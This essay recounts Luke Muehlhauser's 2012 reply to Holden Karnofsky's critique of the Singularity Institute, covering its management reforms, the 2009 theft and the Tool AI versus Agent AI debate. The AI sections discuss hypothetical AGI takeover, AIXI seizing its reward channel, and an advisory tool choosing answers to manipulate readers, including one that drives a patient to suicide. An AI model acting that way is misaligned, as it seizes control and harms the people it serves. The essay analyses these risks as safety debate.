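# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 "Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute"

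## What Karnofsky charged and how the Singularity Institute answered

Luke Muehlhauser published *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* on 10 July 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence (AI). He was then executive director of the Singularity Institute (SI), a small San Francisco Bay Area nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His essay answers *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique that Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had posted on the same forum on 11 May 2012. Karnofsky advised donors not to fund SI. Muehlhauser agreed with much of what Karnofsky wrote about SI as an organization, rejected most of what he wrote about AI, and still asked donors to fund SI.

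GiveWell recommends charities to donors, and in its early years it considered only a few fields, such as international aid, which excluded SI. GiveWell Labs, a newer project, would consider giving opportunities in any sector, so Karnofsky no longer had a reason to put off the readers who kept asking about SI. In June 2010, a GiveWell blog post (GiveWell 2010) had said that SI did not look like a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, and that Karnofsky would attend that year's Singularity Summit, SI's conference, to learn more. In February 2011 he interviewed SI's staff. The notes (Karnofsky 2011) begin with a plan to have a panel of recognized experts sort out the academic literature on subjects such as diet. He also argued the technical questions at length with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of SI, and they published the conversation (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011).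 By May 2012 he had read most of the Sequences, a very long series of essays on rationality by SI's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, so SI's supporters could hardly object that he had not done the reading.

SI hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow in September 2011 and made him executive director that November, though he had never managed anything before. He had been in the post for six months when the critique appeared, so most of the record it criticized was other people's work. It was therefore easier for him than for a founder to be candid about the past. His short tenure also gave Karnofsky little evidence for judging the new leadership, as Karnofsky remarked.

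### Friendly AI, tools and agents

The dispute is about a hypothetical machine, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karnofsky described as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. He summarized SI's case roughly as follows. Somebody may build an AGI within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and it will act to get the highest score it can. Because it will be smarter than everyone, nobody will be able to stop it. What people value is a tiny part of what a machine might pursue, so unless its designers take great care over the utility function, the AGI will in effect wipe out humanity while pursuing something else.

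SI called the alternative Friendly AI (FAI), meaning a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. SI wanted researchers to work out the theory of FAI before anyone built the first AGI. They could then build an FAI themselves or give the theory to whoever was likely to build AGI first.

Karnofsky thought SI had overlooked the most ordinary kind of software, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, considers many routes, scores them by such things as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the highest-scoring action itself instead of explaining the result to a person. Programmers can leave out the acting wherever they can separate it from the calculating. He believed they could separate the two in nearly all existing software, including Siri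 and Watson, the IBM program that had played *Jeopardy!*, and he expected the same of an AGI.

### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky made three objections to SI's argument about AI. The first was that an AGI built to maximize a "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous even if its builders had done everything SI asked. He would still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. The second was that SI neglected the difference between tools and agents, and so steered people toward agents, the more dangerous design. The third was that SI's scenario was conjunctive, meaning that many separate claims had to be true together. For example, powerful specialized software might transform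 the world long before any AGI arrived and make theories written in 2012 useless. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the contrast between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

The first two objections imply that SI's work could do harm, while the third implies that it will probably have no effect. Karnofsky combined them by saying that SI would most likely not affect the risk of human extinction, but that if it did, it would raise it. He did not present this as a proof. He wrote that SI's arguments were too vague to rebut tightly, and he hoped the exchange would show which replies SI wished to defend.

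Karnofsky listed other doubts that people had raised about SI's view: whether AGI was near enough to matter, whether it would be as powerful as SI supposed, and whether a hostile AGI would attack people when it could bargain with them. He set these aside, and if they had been the only objections, he would have found SI's scenario likely enough to justify investment. He objected to SI's particular account of the danger and to SI itself, but he regarded reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) as a promising field for philanthropy. GiveWell Labs meant to look into it.

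The second half of the critique concerned competence. GiveWell normally looked for charities that repeat an activity with a known record of success. SI had no such activity, so Karnofsky relied on his impression of the people and the institution, and warned that this might strike some readers as personal. He gave five reasons for doubt. SI had published an enormous amount without clearly answering his three objections. It lacked impressive endorsements, and he had seen no statement from its well-known supporters Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil endorsing its specific views. It had avoided tests that might have exposed failure, such as trying to produce inventions that outsiders would recognize as valuable. Its staff and admirers seemed to consider themselves unusually rational, on what he considered thin evidence. Finally, SI seemed to spend most of its time on blogging and rationality training,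 and little on AI research. He also cited the theft of $118,803 from SI in 2009.

Some of SI's supporters answered all of these objections by telling Karnofsky that the stakes are so high that SI deserves money even if its arguments are weak, its staff mediocre and its chance of success minute. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, an argument that uses an enormous promised benefit to justify acting on a negligible probability. He rejected it, and pointed out that SI's most prominent figures, including Yudkowsky, had publicly rejected it too. Muehlhauser repeated in his July reply that SI did not rely on tiny probabilities, because it thought the probability of a large impact was not tiny. Without the appeal to a minute chance, SI's case depended on the quality of its arguments and staff, both of which Karnofsky doubted.

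Karnofsky suggested that donors set on reducing existential risk use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that lets them donate now and recommend grants later. He thought that withholding money from SI in this way would serve SI's own mission better than giving to it, partly because of the incentive it created. Still, the case for SI having some funding seemed to him stronger than the case for its having as much as it did.

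### What Karnofsky hoped would happen

Karnofsky wrote that he did not want to hurt SI and that any of three results, alone or in combination, would satisfy him. New arguments might persuade him that SI was an outstanding opportunity, and he would then probably try to raise money for it. SI might accept his objections, work harder to meet them, and be a more effective organization a few years later. Or SI might prove unable or unwilling to change, its supporters might side with him, and their money would go to other ways of doing good. He argued that any of these results would help SI's mission, even if it did not help SI itself.

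Muehlhauser responded to all three outcomes in July. He hoped for the first but did not expect Karnofsky to change his mind overnight, because there were too many possible objections that Karnofsky had not yet heard answered well. He wrote that the second was already partly true, since he had accepted many of the complaints, especially those about past competence, and had started work on them before the critique appeared. He thought the third unlikely because SI was already changing. He admitted that SI might still fail to raise enough money, possibly because of the changes themselves, since better administration costs money and does not excite donors.

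"In part" describes the second outcome accurately, though perhaps generously. Karnofsky had asked SI for an admission and then, some years later, a better organization. By July 2012 SI could offer the admission and a list of reforms, but could only predict that it would become a better organization. The admission was also limited, since Muehlhauser mostly denied Karnofsky's objections about AI.

Muehlhauser had read the critique in draft, and Karnofsky printed Muehlhauser's response at the top of the published version. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or "incorrect but not addressed by SI ...". He put the complaint about Tool AI in the second group. Karnofsky counted this response in SI's favor, as a sign that SI would work on the problems.

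The head of a charity rarely signs such a verdict. Both halves of it fault SI, since even where Karnofsky was wrong, SI had failed to publish the answer. This largely concedes the first of his five doubts about SI's competence, that its public arguments were weak. But apart from past competence and Tool AI, a reader in May could not tell which complaints Muehlhauser thought correct and which merely unanswered.

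### The official answer

Karnofsky expected more comments than he could read, and he told readers that posting one was unlikely to change his mind. But he offered to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words from SI, provided that its executive director or a majority of its board approved them as SI's authorized response and cleared them for public release. This material could lower his opinion of SI as well as raise it, so SI had a reason to choose it well. He said he might also change his views if SI secured more impressive achievements or endorsements.

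Muehlhauser designated three texts. The first was a long comment he had posted under the critique in May, which contrasts SI before September 2011 with SI at the time of writing, reform by reform. The second was a post by Yudkowsky, online by 20 June, and the third was the July essay. They totaled 13,940 words by Muehlhauser's count, a little over a quarter of the allowance. This restraint has some merit, given Karnofsky's complaint that SI wrote a great deal and answered little.

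In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) addressed only the one of Karnofsky's topics that he felt required him, and left the others to his colleagues. Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman contributed to the post, but Yudkowsky made the final edit. He argued that building a safe tool would take nearly the same experts as building a safe agent, that tools have hidden dangers of their own, and that thinkers had proposed so many different "obvious" solutions that SI had not been negligent by not discussing this one. He concluded that the world needed full-time specialists in the safety of AI designs, whichever design proved best.

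Muehlhauser's July essay had to cover everything else and tie the pieces together. It opens with three short sections that make a positive case before rebutting anything. In the first, he argues that people who value future generations should care greatly about existential risk, relying on a long quotation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The second presents AI as probably the most important of these risks. In the third, he compares SI with Bostrom's institute, the only other organization he saw working so directly on the problem, and claims that SI can do several useful things more efficiently than anyone else.

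Muehlhauser then goes through the critique in order, quoting passages and answering them, from GiveWell Labs and the three outcomes to the theft and Pascal's Mugging. He answers the point about the donor-advised fund in the summary that follows. He also invites questions in a fixed format, each quoting the exact claim at issue, and promises that SI will reply to every question that follows the format. He wants to use the exchanges as material for a list of frequently asked questions.

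The order of the essay helps its case. A reader who accepts the opening sections reaches the complaints about SI already believing that its cause matters more than any other and that only two organizations work on it directly. Failings that would disqualify an ordinary charity then look like reasons to repair this one. Karnofsky noticed this and, in his response under the essay, rejected the starting point, saying he would compare SI with every organization that asks for donations.

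Muehlhauser's point-by-point replies varied in depth. Karnofsky had complained that SI had not written down its answers, and some of the replies still relied on work that had not been written. For the flaws in Karnofsky's reasoning about Pascal's Mugging, Muehlhauser referred readers to a forthcoming post by Steven Kaas. His broadest argument for worrying about AI was a compressed version of a paper that he, Shulman, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead had outlined but not written. He attributed such gaps to a lack of resources and agreed that SI's arguments were often vague.

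## The organizational failings Muehlhauser conceded

Muehlhauser conceded the most about SI's competence in his May 2012 comment on Karnofsky's critique. Karnofsky had written that the new leadership might bring some improvement in the coming years. Muehlhauser replied that much of it had already happened since September 2011, when SI hired him and a new director of development, Louie Helm. Claiming credit for the reforms meant disclosing how little had been in place before them.

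### The reforms

The main entries in his before-and-after comparison were these:

| Area | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | No strategic plan | A plan with input from all staff and the board's approval |
| Oversight | Very little direct management of staff or projects; no worklogs | Muehlhauser monitors every project, meets each employee regularly and reads their worklogs; staff and board read his |
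| Division of labor | Staff do nearly all the work | Remote collaborators do most of it |
| Donor records | No donor database, or a very broken one | A comprehensive database |
| Expenses | Almost no tracking of what major projects cost | Detailed tracking wherever possible, with a summary for the board |
| Bookkeeping | SI ignores its accountant's recommendations | SI consults experts on best practice and looks for a bookkeeper |
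| Publications | Very few peer-reviewed papers | More due in 2012 than in all past years combined |
| Research agenda | No list of the problems SI is working on | A long list with references |

Muehlhauser claimed only that SI was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". He also credited Amy Willey, whom SI had hired in December 2009. She had built a working board that met monthly from February 2010, started monthly financial reports in December 2010, and helped cancel programs that returned little for their cost.

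Several entries in the right-hand column were still plans. SI had not found a bookkeeper by May, and Muehlhauser was still interviewing candidates in July. SI's main technical result, a theory of rational choice called timeless decision theory, had no write-up that most researchers in the field could follow. Muehlhauser had contracted the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write one for a leading journal.

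The promise about papers was also easy to keep because SI had published so little. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), which uses SI's older abbreviation, a LessWrong member with no ties to SI reviewed its tax filings and achievements. The reviewer judged 2009 more productive than 2008 and listed five papers and five talks for that year. Four of the papers went to two conferences on computing and philosophy, and four of the talks were at SI's own Singularity Summit. The reviewer was impressed overall and decided to donate, but still wondered how donors could verify the value of SI's core research.

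In May 2012 Muehlhauser had a dozen papers in development. He directed each one and planned to write the final draft, but he expected remote researchers to put in all but 5 to 20 percent of the hours. When commenters asked why he deserved so much support before making any discovery, he answered that his papers barely counted as original research because they mostly summarized and clarified other people's ideas, work he thought the field badly needed. SI would have to hire someone else to produce new results in decision theory and FAI theory, but the people it approached kept refusing, including two in the previous three weeks. The reforms could therefore multiply SI's publications quickly without doing much for the research SI considered most important.

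### The theft

Karnofsky's most concrete complaint was about the stolen $118,803, which was equivalent to about 22 percent of SI's $541,080 budget for that year. He thought a theft that large in such a small organization showed a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. He also wanted SI to explain clearly and publicly what had happened and where the legal case stood.

*Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* answers him on the theft in two short paragraphs. Two former employees had stolen the money. Earlier in 2012, SI had won stipulated judgments (court orders on terms both sides accept) requiring them to repay everything, and it had recovered several thousand dollars so far. In May, Muehlhauser had reported judgments for much of the sum and court dates for the rest, so the case had advanced since then, but more than nine-tenths of the money had not been recovered.

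SI's accounts of the theft differ slightly on when it happened and who was responsible. In his May comment, Muehlhauser dated it to 2010. But *SIAI—An Examination* records that SI reported the loss for 2009, and Michael Vassar of SI wrote to supporters about it in December 2009, so 2010 looks like a mistake. SI's tax filing blamed a contractor, while Muehlhauser blamed two former employees. SI may have learned more after filing, or he may have used "employees" loosely. He did not explain the difference. He also did not explain how the thieves had gained access to the money, which was the part of Karnofsky's request that would have helped a donor judge the new controls.

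Those controls were simple. SI had merged its bank accounts so that there were fewer to watch. At least three staff members checked them regularly, as did the treasurer, who was neither an employee nor a board member. A commenter in May suggested that SI also require two people to handle any large payment, with a threshold of perhaps $5,000 or $10,000. That rule would make theft harder to commit, whereas the controls Muehlhauser described would help SI notice a theft early.

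In July another commenter told a friend, an accounting and finance major, about the theft. The friend asked whether an outside accountant audited SI's statements, found no sign that one did, and advised against donating. Muehlhauser replied that SI first needed a bookkeeper to get its books in good enough order to be audited. An outside accountant already prepared SI's tax returns. He believed that many or most charities of SI's size went without audits because of the cost, though he admitted he could be wrong. He offered to set aside any donations earmarked for an audit. Finding a firm to do the audit for free was around number 27 on his list of urgent tasks.

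Yudkowsky added that the tax authorities' standard was to start outside accounting at $2 million a year in donations, and that SI had recently passed a tax audit. Muehlhauser corrected him on both points, saying that the $2 million threshold was a California rule and that SI was still "in the process of passing" an audit for 2010. Another commenter was unmoved, and pointed out that a family company with less revenue than SI kept its books in order.

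An audit would probably not have caught the thieves. *A Primer on Detecting, Preventing and Investigating Fraud*, a guide from the law firm Venable, cites an estimate by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that independent audits uncover less than 4 percent of frauds. The guide still calls external audits necessary, because auditors can confirm that an organization follows its own financial controls. SI could not yet offer donors that assurance because its books, by Muehlhauser's account, were still not ready for an audit more than two years after the theft.

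Muehlhauser also thought that donors would punish SI for its honesty. He knew of a charity that had lost more and told nobody. A participant in the board's discussion recalled that the board foresaw the embarrassment and reported the theft anyway, partly because an embezzler typically moves through many charities before one of them prosecutes. Such thefts seem fairly common. KQED's *Local Nonprofits on List of Organizations Hit by Theft, Fraud* describes a *Washington Post* investigation that found more than 1,000 nonprofits reporting diverted assets between 2008 and 2012, mostly through theft or embezzlement. The board deserves more credit for going to court than for disclosing the theft, since SI probably had little choice about disclosure. According to Venable, larger nonprofits have had to disclose any theft above 5 percent of their receipts or assets since 2008, and SI's loss was far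 above that.

### Money or judgment

Muehlhauser's list of reforms started a public argument between him and Yudkowsky, who had founded SI. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements "would not and could not have happened without more funding" than SI had received in earlier years. He argued that if all donors had waited for reforms before giving, there would have been no reforms. This was a direct answer to Karnofsky's advice to withhold money.

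Muehlhauser sorted the reforms by cost. The donor database, strategic plan, monthly reports, worklogs and closer watch on the bank accounts had cost very little. He had written the list of research problems in 16 hours, and several websites and bibliographies had taken him 10 to 25 hours each. Better bookkeeping, the new website and the research papers cost more, but still less than things SI had chosen to pay for earlier, such as Ben Goertzel's AGI research or apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows.

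Yudkowsky answered by listing things that had cost money: Willey, Muehlhauser, Helm, the Center for Applied Rationality (a training group that SI was spinning off), and "trying things until something worked". Muehlhauser did not accept this either. He wrote that many of the reforms had not required any of those three people, and that a decently rational person does not simply try things until something works. Despite his inexperience, he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned SI's advisors, most said that nobody from SI had ever asked them for advice. Donor databases, worklogs and expense tracking all came from a beginner's handbook on running nonprofits. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things", he concluded; "it was a gap in general rationality." He added that as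 an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate to SI, and that he was not the only one there who did.

After he and Muehlhauser talked in private, Yudkowsky explained that he had not meant to blame SI's troubles on a lack of funds. He had known that he could not run the organization himself, and the people he hoped would run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences had not succeeded either. Donations had kept SI going long enough to hire Muehlhauser and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director. Muehlhauser said he now thought more highly of Yudkowsky's general rationality. Several apparent blunders, which he did not name, now looked to him like "non-mistakes or not-so-forseeable mistakes".

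Other people's recollections also make SI's failings look less severe. Yudkowsky had read the handbook in 2000, when he was founding SI, though Muehlhauser had heard that SI never read it. Muehlhauser had also heard that SI never made such plans, but an insider remembered several attempts at a strategy document, which took between 400 and 1,800 hours before the writers gave up. A commenter who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and two smaller charities grow thought SI's history quite normal, because volunteers with a cause commonly take years to become a professionally run organization and feel stupid afterwards.

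Yudkowsky's clarified claim is compatible with Muehlhauser's, since the reforms themselves were cheap but SI needed money to survive until it found someone who would carry them out. If SI already had the instructions and had spent hundreds of hours on plans, it mainly lacked a capable manager. That is a milder criticism of the founders than calling them irrational, but it is not much more reassuring to a donor, because it means the reforms depended heavily on one new director. It also means earlier donors had paid for years of work by an organization without a functioning donor database.

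### The charges he conceded in part

In July, Muehlhauser partly conceded four further complaints about competence. He was frank that SI's arguments were unclear. *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* quotes a writer, Chris Hallquist, who had tried to summarize Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson and found that even his best guesses about the gaps in Yudkowsky's arguments left him with very little. "I know the feeling!" Muehlhauser commented. He listed six documents he had produced to remedy this, and attributed the remaining lack of clarity to a shortage of people who could do the work and would accept a nonprofit salary and a stalled academic career. This explanation is only partly convincing, because his remarks in May had shown how much one person could write up in 10 or 20 hours. Answering hundreds of objections would take much longer, but Karnofsky had asked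 for clear answers to three.

Muehlhauser's other defense was that SI had raised awareness of AI risk well, through the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. He thought these had done more than a set of clear academic papers normally would. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because readers can become aware of a danger without having an argument they can check.

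Muehlhauser agreed that SI generally lacked impressive endorsements, despite three from celebrities on its new donation page. He was prouder that the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, spent several pages on AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work. This shows that experts took the subject seriously, but it isn't an endorsement of SI. He did not use better evidence from a 2011 exchange between Jaan Tallinn and Karnofsky. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AI researcher at Google, as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". Tallinn seems to have overstated Looks's position by calling him Google's lead AGI developer, since Google did not really have an AGI team, according to a correction under the July essay.

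Muehlhauser explained SI's shortage of endorsements by saying that, to his knowledge, it had not tried very hard to get them. If so, the shortage is weaker evidence about the quality of SI's arguments than Karnofsky supposed, since he had reasoned that an organization making such momentous claims would attract prominent backers if it argued them well. But Karnofsky was also judging SI's competence, and an organization that wants to warn the world of a danger neglects an obvious part of its job if it doesn't try hard to get eminent people to support the warning publicly.

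Karnofsky welcomed SI's new strategic plan and monthly reports as steps toward openness, but he found in them no clear measure by which SI had agreed to be judged. Their goals were either very basic, such as designing a website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser answered that SI had often considered developing commercial products, as Karnofsky suggested, but that most would distract it from its mission. He agreed that SI should test itself wherever it could, and noted that a forecast about the next 30 years does not provide quick feedback. He added that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute faced the same difficulty and had still earned peer-reviewed publications and major awards. This candid comparison supports Karnofsky's criticism, because it shows that outsiders could judge research of this kind, though SI had seldom asked them to.

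The two men disagreed most sharply about rationality. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences and found little in them to dispute, but he did not think they proved that their author was unusually rational, any more than sensible essays on basketball prove that the essayist can play. He thought the best evidence would be widely recognizable success, such as profitable companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations, wealth or power. He also thought that overconfidence was doing SI practical harm. When outsiders rejected its arguments, SI seemed too ready to blame their inferior rationality instead of reexamining the arguments.

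In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser objected that this misunderstands rationality as cognitive scientists use the word. He argued that rationality predicts success only when other things are equal and, citing the psychologist Keith Stanovich, that it predicts success weakly, at least at the levels people can currently be trained to reach. He joked that anyone who wants success more reliably should inherit a billion dollars or, failing that, grow up with an excellent work ethic. He still conceded much of the point. He believed SI's staff were more rational than most people, but thought that they, himself included, had often overestimated themselves and that SI's leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development".

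Karnofsky wrote in a comment on the essay that rationality is a strong but imperfect predictor of success among people as privileged as most of SI's staff and supporters, who have their basic needs met and have had access to education. This restriction is sensible, because poverty and poor schooling can hide the effect of good judgment. He agreed that success is not part of the definition of rationality, but considered it the best evidence of rationality. Muehlhauser replied that the studies behind his claim had tested privileged Westerners, the group Karnofsky meant, and wondered whether Karnofsky had a different measure of rationality in mind.

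If rationality means what psychologists' tests measure, Muehlhauser has the stronger argument, since he could point to studies and Karnofsky offered none. But if rationality strongly predicts success, SI's thin record counts against its claim to be unusually rational. If it predicts success only weakly, the claim may survive, but it gives donors little reason to expect SI to succeed. Muehlhauser himself agreed in May that the number of easy improvements still undone in September 2011 was some evidence against the staff's general rationality. This was consistent with his defense, because he was judging decisions, such as never telephoning the advisors, rather than wealth or fame. Asked whether this evidence was enough to make him agree with Karnofsky, he said "Probably not" and that the two were still discussing it in private.

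A commenter suggested that Muehlhauser and Karnofsky were talking about different abilities. Psychologists mostly test for clear-cut errors, such as letting a random number influence an estimate of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Few people's lives go wrong because of such errors. The commenter thought Karnofsky was unusually good at avoiding practical errors that the tests do not measure and that matter far more to an organization. SI's staff could therefore score well on the tests and still manage SI badly.

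## The arguments about AI that Muehlhauser disputed

Muehlhauser conceded far less about AI than about management. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he agreed that SI had explained itself badly but thought all three of Karnofsky's objections failed once readers understood SI's position. That position was broader than the plan Karnofsky had criticized, which was to build a Friendly AI or write the theory for one. Muehlhauser mostly defended the need for full-time experts on all kinds of AI risk.

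### The danger of a Friendly AI

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for putting the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent. To illustrate the risk, he cited a LessWrong comment in which Wei Dai compared Friendly AI with cryptography. After decades of practice, cryptographers still produce security proofs that turn out to contain mistakes or rely on the wrong definition of security. Dai expected proofs of an AI's safety to be harder, without decades to refine them. Karnofsky thought that even this understated the risk. The programmers might express their values correctly and find that the values themselves led to disaster. Or the AI might have good goals but a faulty model of the world, and the fault might appear only after it had greatly changed its surroundings.

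Muehlhauser replied with more reasons why an attempt to build an FAI might fail. An AI might start with the right goals and lose them when it revised its ontology, its list of what the world contains. The best researchers humanity can produce might not be smart enough to build an FAI, and there might be nobody altruistic enough to build one instead of an AI that would make them king of the universe. The idea of an FAI might even be incoherent, because nothing yet proves that an agent can stably optimize the world according to a set of preferences, whereas the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible. He still wanted SI to try, because he thought that people who built a powerful AI without trying as hard as they could to make it friendly would almost certainly build an unfriendly one.

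These positions are compatible. Suppose a carefully built FAI causes catastrophe 90 percent of the time and a carelessly built AI does so 99 percent of the time. Taking care then raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 percent to 10 percent. Karnofsky's pessimistic estimate would be a reason to stop working on FAI only if people had a safer option, such as building another kind of AI or none at all.

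Yudkowsky challenged the estimate itself, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred of the best-qualified people would miss something. He argued that the human mind is complicated but finite, so the number of traps in describing what people want is also finite. He said he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if humanity had two hundred years to work on the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the task is impossible in principle, but it doesn't address Karnofsky's main worry. He feared the first launch because a wrong guess would have unacceptable consequences.

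### Tools and agents

The tool Karnofsky described would show its best plan, the probable effects of that plan along the way, and other plans that score well. *Tools versus agents*, a post about his distinction, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, either to kill everybody or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, but a person reading a tool's list could reject it.

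Karnofsky anticipated some replies. He argued that a tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it and explain why, and that if a tool works by improving its own code, programmers can make the process stop after a set number of rounds. He also thought people could eventually move from tools to agents, because a tool with the abilities of an AGI could help them design a safe agent. They could inspect the tool's reasoning and test a utility function by experiment before giving that function to anything that acts. He thought such a tool might help so much that all earlier work on FAI theory would be worthless.

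Muehlhauser took his two main answers from Yudkowsky's June post. One was that tools and agents need the same experts. A machine that only gives advice still needs a predictive model of the world, and it has to locate the user inside that model to advise them. Yudkowsky illustrated the experts' skill with AIXI, a mathematical specification of a general AI by the researcher Marcus Hutter. An expert who reads the equations can see that AIXI would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards, and that it might drop an anvil on its own head because it does not represent itself as part of the world. Yudkowsky thought that restricting such an expert to agents was like supposing that someone who optimizes sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. But AIXI is itself an agent, so the example shows that the skill exists, not how much of it applies to tools.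 Yudkowsky conceded that experts would have one less part of the work to do if a tool could not modify itself.

Muehlhauser's other answer was that tools have hidden dangers. He gave no examples and referred readers to Yudkowsky, who had several. A tool might propose a DNA sequence that produces a protein to cure cancer, and people might have no way of checking that the protein would fold as predicted. The programmers could require the tool to prefer plans that people understand, but it would then be choosing among explanations by their effect on the reader. A commenter had given an example of what might follow, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is near and unavoidable, which leads the patient to commit suicide and so eliminates the disease at no cost.

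That tool picks an answer for its effect on the person who reads it, which Karnofsky's does not do. Google Maps has no model of the driver and reports the best route it finds. Yudkowsky is more convincing about the difficulty of summarizing. The full reason for a move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, and some rule has to select the few a person will see. Karnofsky offered no such rule for a machine much cleverer than its reader. He thought programmers would manage, because they already build clear displays for software that reasons nothing like a person. He later attributed the dispute to differing intuitions about a technology whose details were mostly unknown, which seems right.

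In the body of his essay, Muehlhauser wrote that Tool AI "isn't that much safer" than Agent AI, but in the summary he made the weaker claim that it "isn't necessarily much safer". Yudkowsky's examples support the weaker claim. They show that a tool could be dangerous, which Karnofsky had never denied, but not how its dangers compare with an agent's.

### The seventh team

Muehlhauser also argued that safe tools would not be enough. Agents are powerful, so people have an incentive to build them. Even if the first six teams are careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent that destroys the world. He credited Karnofsky with not claiming that tools alone would solve the problem.

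Karnofsky had answered a version of this argument in May. He argued that a programmer who unleashes an AGI in the hope of gaining power is already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and so is unlikely to slow the project down to use FAI theory. The appropriate remedy, in his view, is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. Muehlhauser's July essay does not address this objection, though it is a serious one. FAI theory might help a seventh team that is merely in a hurry, provided the theory is easy to apply, but it would not stop a reckless team. A commenter argued that only an FAI already in operation could protect people from such a team. But somebody would have to launch that FAI, and Karnofsky expected the launch to end in catastrophe.

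Muehlhauser was right about the incentive to build agents. The chatbots that made AI popular mostly displayed text and left any action to the reader. By 2026 the leading companies were also selling agents that write and run code and operate other software, often without a person approving each step. Yudkowsky had argued in 2012, using factory robots and high-frequency trading programs as examples, that human advice is often too slow or too expensive to be worth having. Karnofsky was also partly right. The same model can often serve as a tool or as an agent, depending on the software around it and the permissions its user grants, which is roughly the separation he expected.

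The popularity of agents does not show whether tools are safer, since customers may well prefer the more dangerous product. Nor does it show that SI's approach was right. The 2012 argument about Friendly AI was largely about how to write an explicit utility function, and developers now train their models on enormous amounts of data instead of writing one into them.

### Whether one objection depends on the other

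Muehlhauser claimed that Karnofsky's objection to Friendly AI "punts to" his objection about tools, so that if the one about tools fails, both do. His reasoning in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* comes to this:

1. The danger of a Friendly AI shows at most that FAI theory can reduce the risk by a limited amount.
2. A limited reduction counts against working on FAI theory only if some alternative would reduce the risk more.
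3. The alternative is Tool AI.
4. Tool AI is not much safer than Agent AI.
5. Therefore the danger of a Friendly AI does not count against working on FAI theory.

The conclusion follows only if Tool AI is the sole alternative. Muehlhauser had some excuse for reading Karnofsky that way, because Karnofsky had ended his discussion of Friendly AI by calling the distinction between tools and agents "at least one concept" with more potential to reduce risks. But "at least one" leaves room for others, and in a comment on the July essay Karnofsky rejected the third premise outright. He argued that even if tools turned out to be no safer, there might be safer approaches that SI hadn't thought of, or that future tools and progress on AGI would make possible. SI was promoting one particular approach, which he thought was highly dangerous.

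Muehlhauser stood by his claim. He replied that a self-improving agent was only one of the approaches SI was considering, and that deciding which was best was part of the FAI team's job. He wrote that they seemed to be talking past each other for the moment. Karnofsky was objecting to the launch of an AI, while Muehlhauser was defending the employment of people who would study whether and how to launch one. Karnofsky's objection does not apply to a team that is free to conclude that nobody should build a Friendly agent, but it does apply to SI's hope of building one itself, even if everything Yudkowsky wrote about tools is correct.

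A commenter noticed that Muehlhauser had treated managing AI risk and building an FAI as the same thing, though many people believe there is another alternative, which is for governments to ban dangerous research. Muehlhauser answered that nuclear weapons require rare fissile material and heavy equipment, which governments can track to some degree, while AI research requires a few computers. Inspectors would also struggle to recognize dangerous code before anyone had built a dangerous AI. Another reader suggested slowing down computing in general. Muehlhauser agreed that this should delay AGI, because people with less hardware need cleverer programs. But any country that slowed down would fall behind the rest, so he thought a slowdown would require some kind of world government.

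These are good reasons to expect a ban to be hard. But the inference holds only if a ban is less promising than Friendly AI. Muehlhauser did not compare the two, and he had just described Friendly AI as possibly beyond human ability and possibly incoherent.

### How many things have to be true

When Karnofsky complained that SI's scenario was too conjunctive, he was mostly questioning whether its work would be relevant. He thought FAI theory would matter only if AI jumped suddenly from specialized programs to AGI, and he compared some of SI's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He also suspected that friendliness might come along with intelligence. As far as he knew, Watson's programmers could judge its intelligence only by comparing its answers with a well-informed person's, and Siri's makers could judge its intelligence only by whether it helped people. If AGI developed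 in the same way, he thought, its makers would build in friendliness without needing a separate theory of it.

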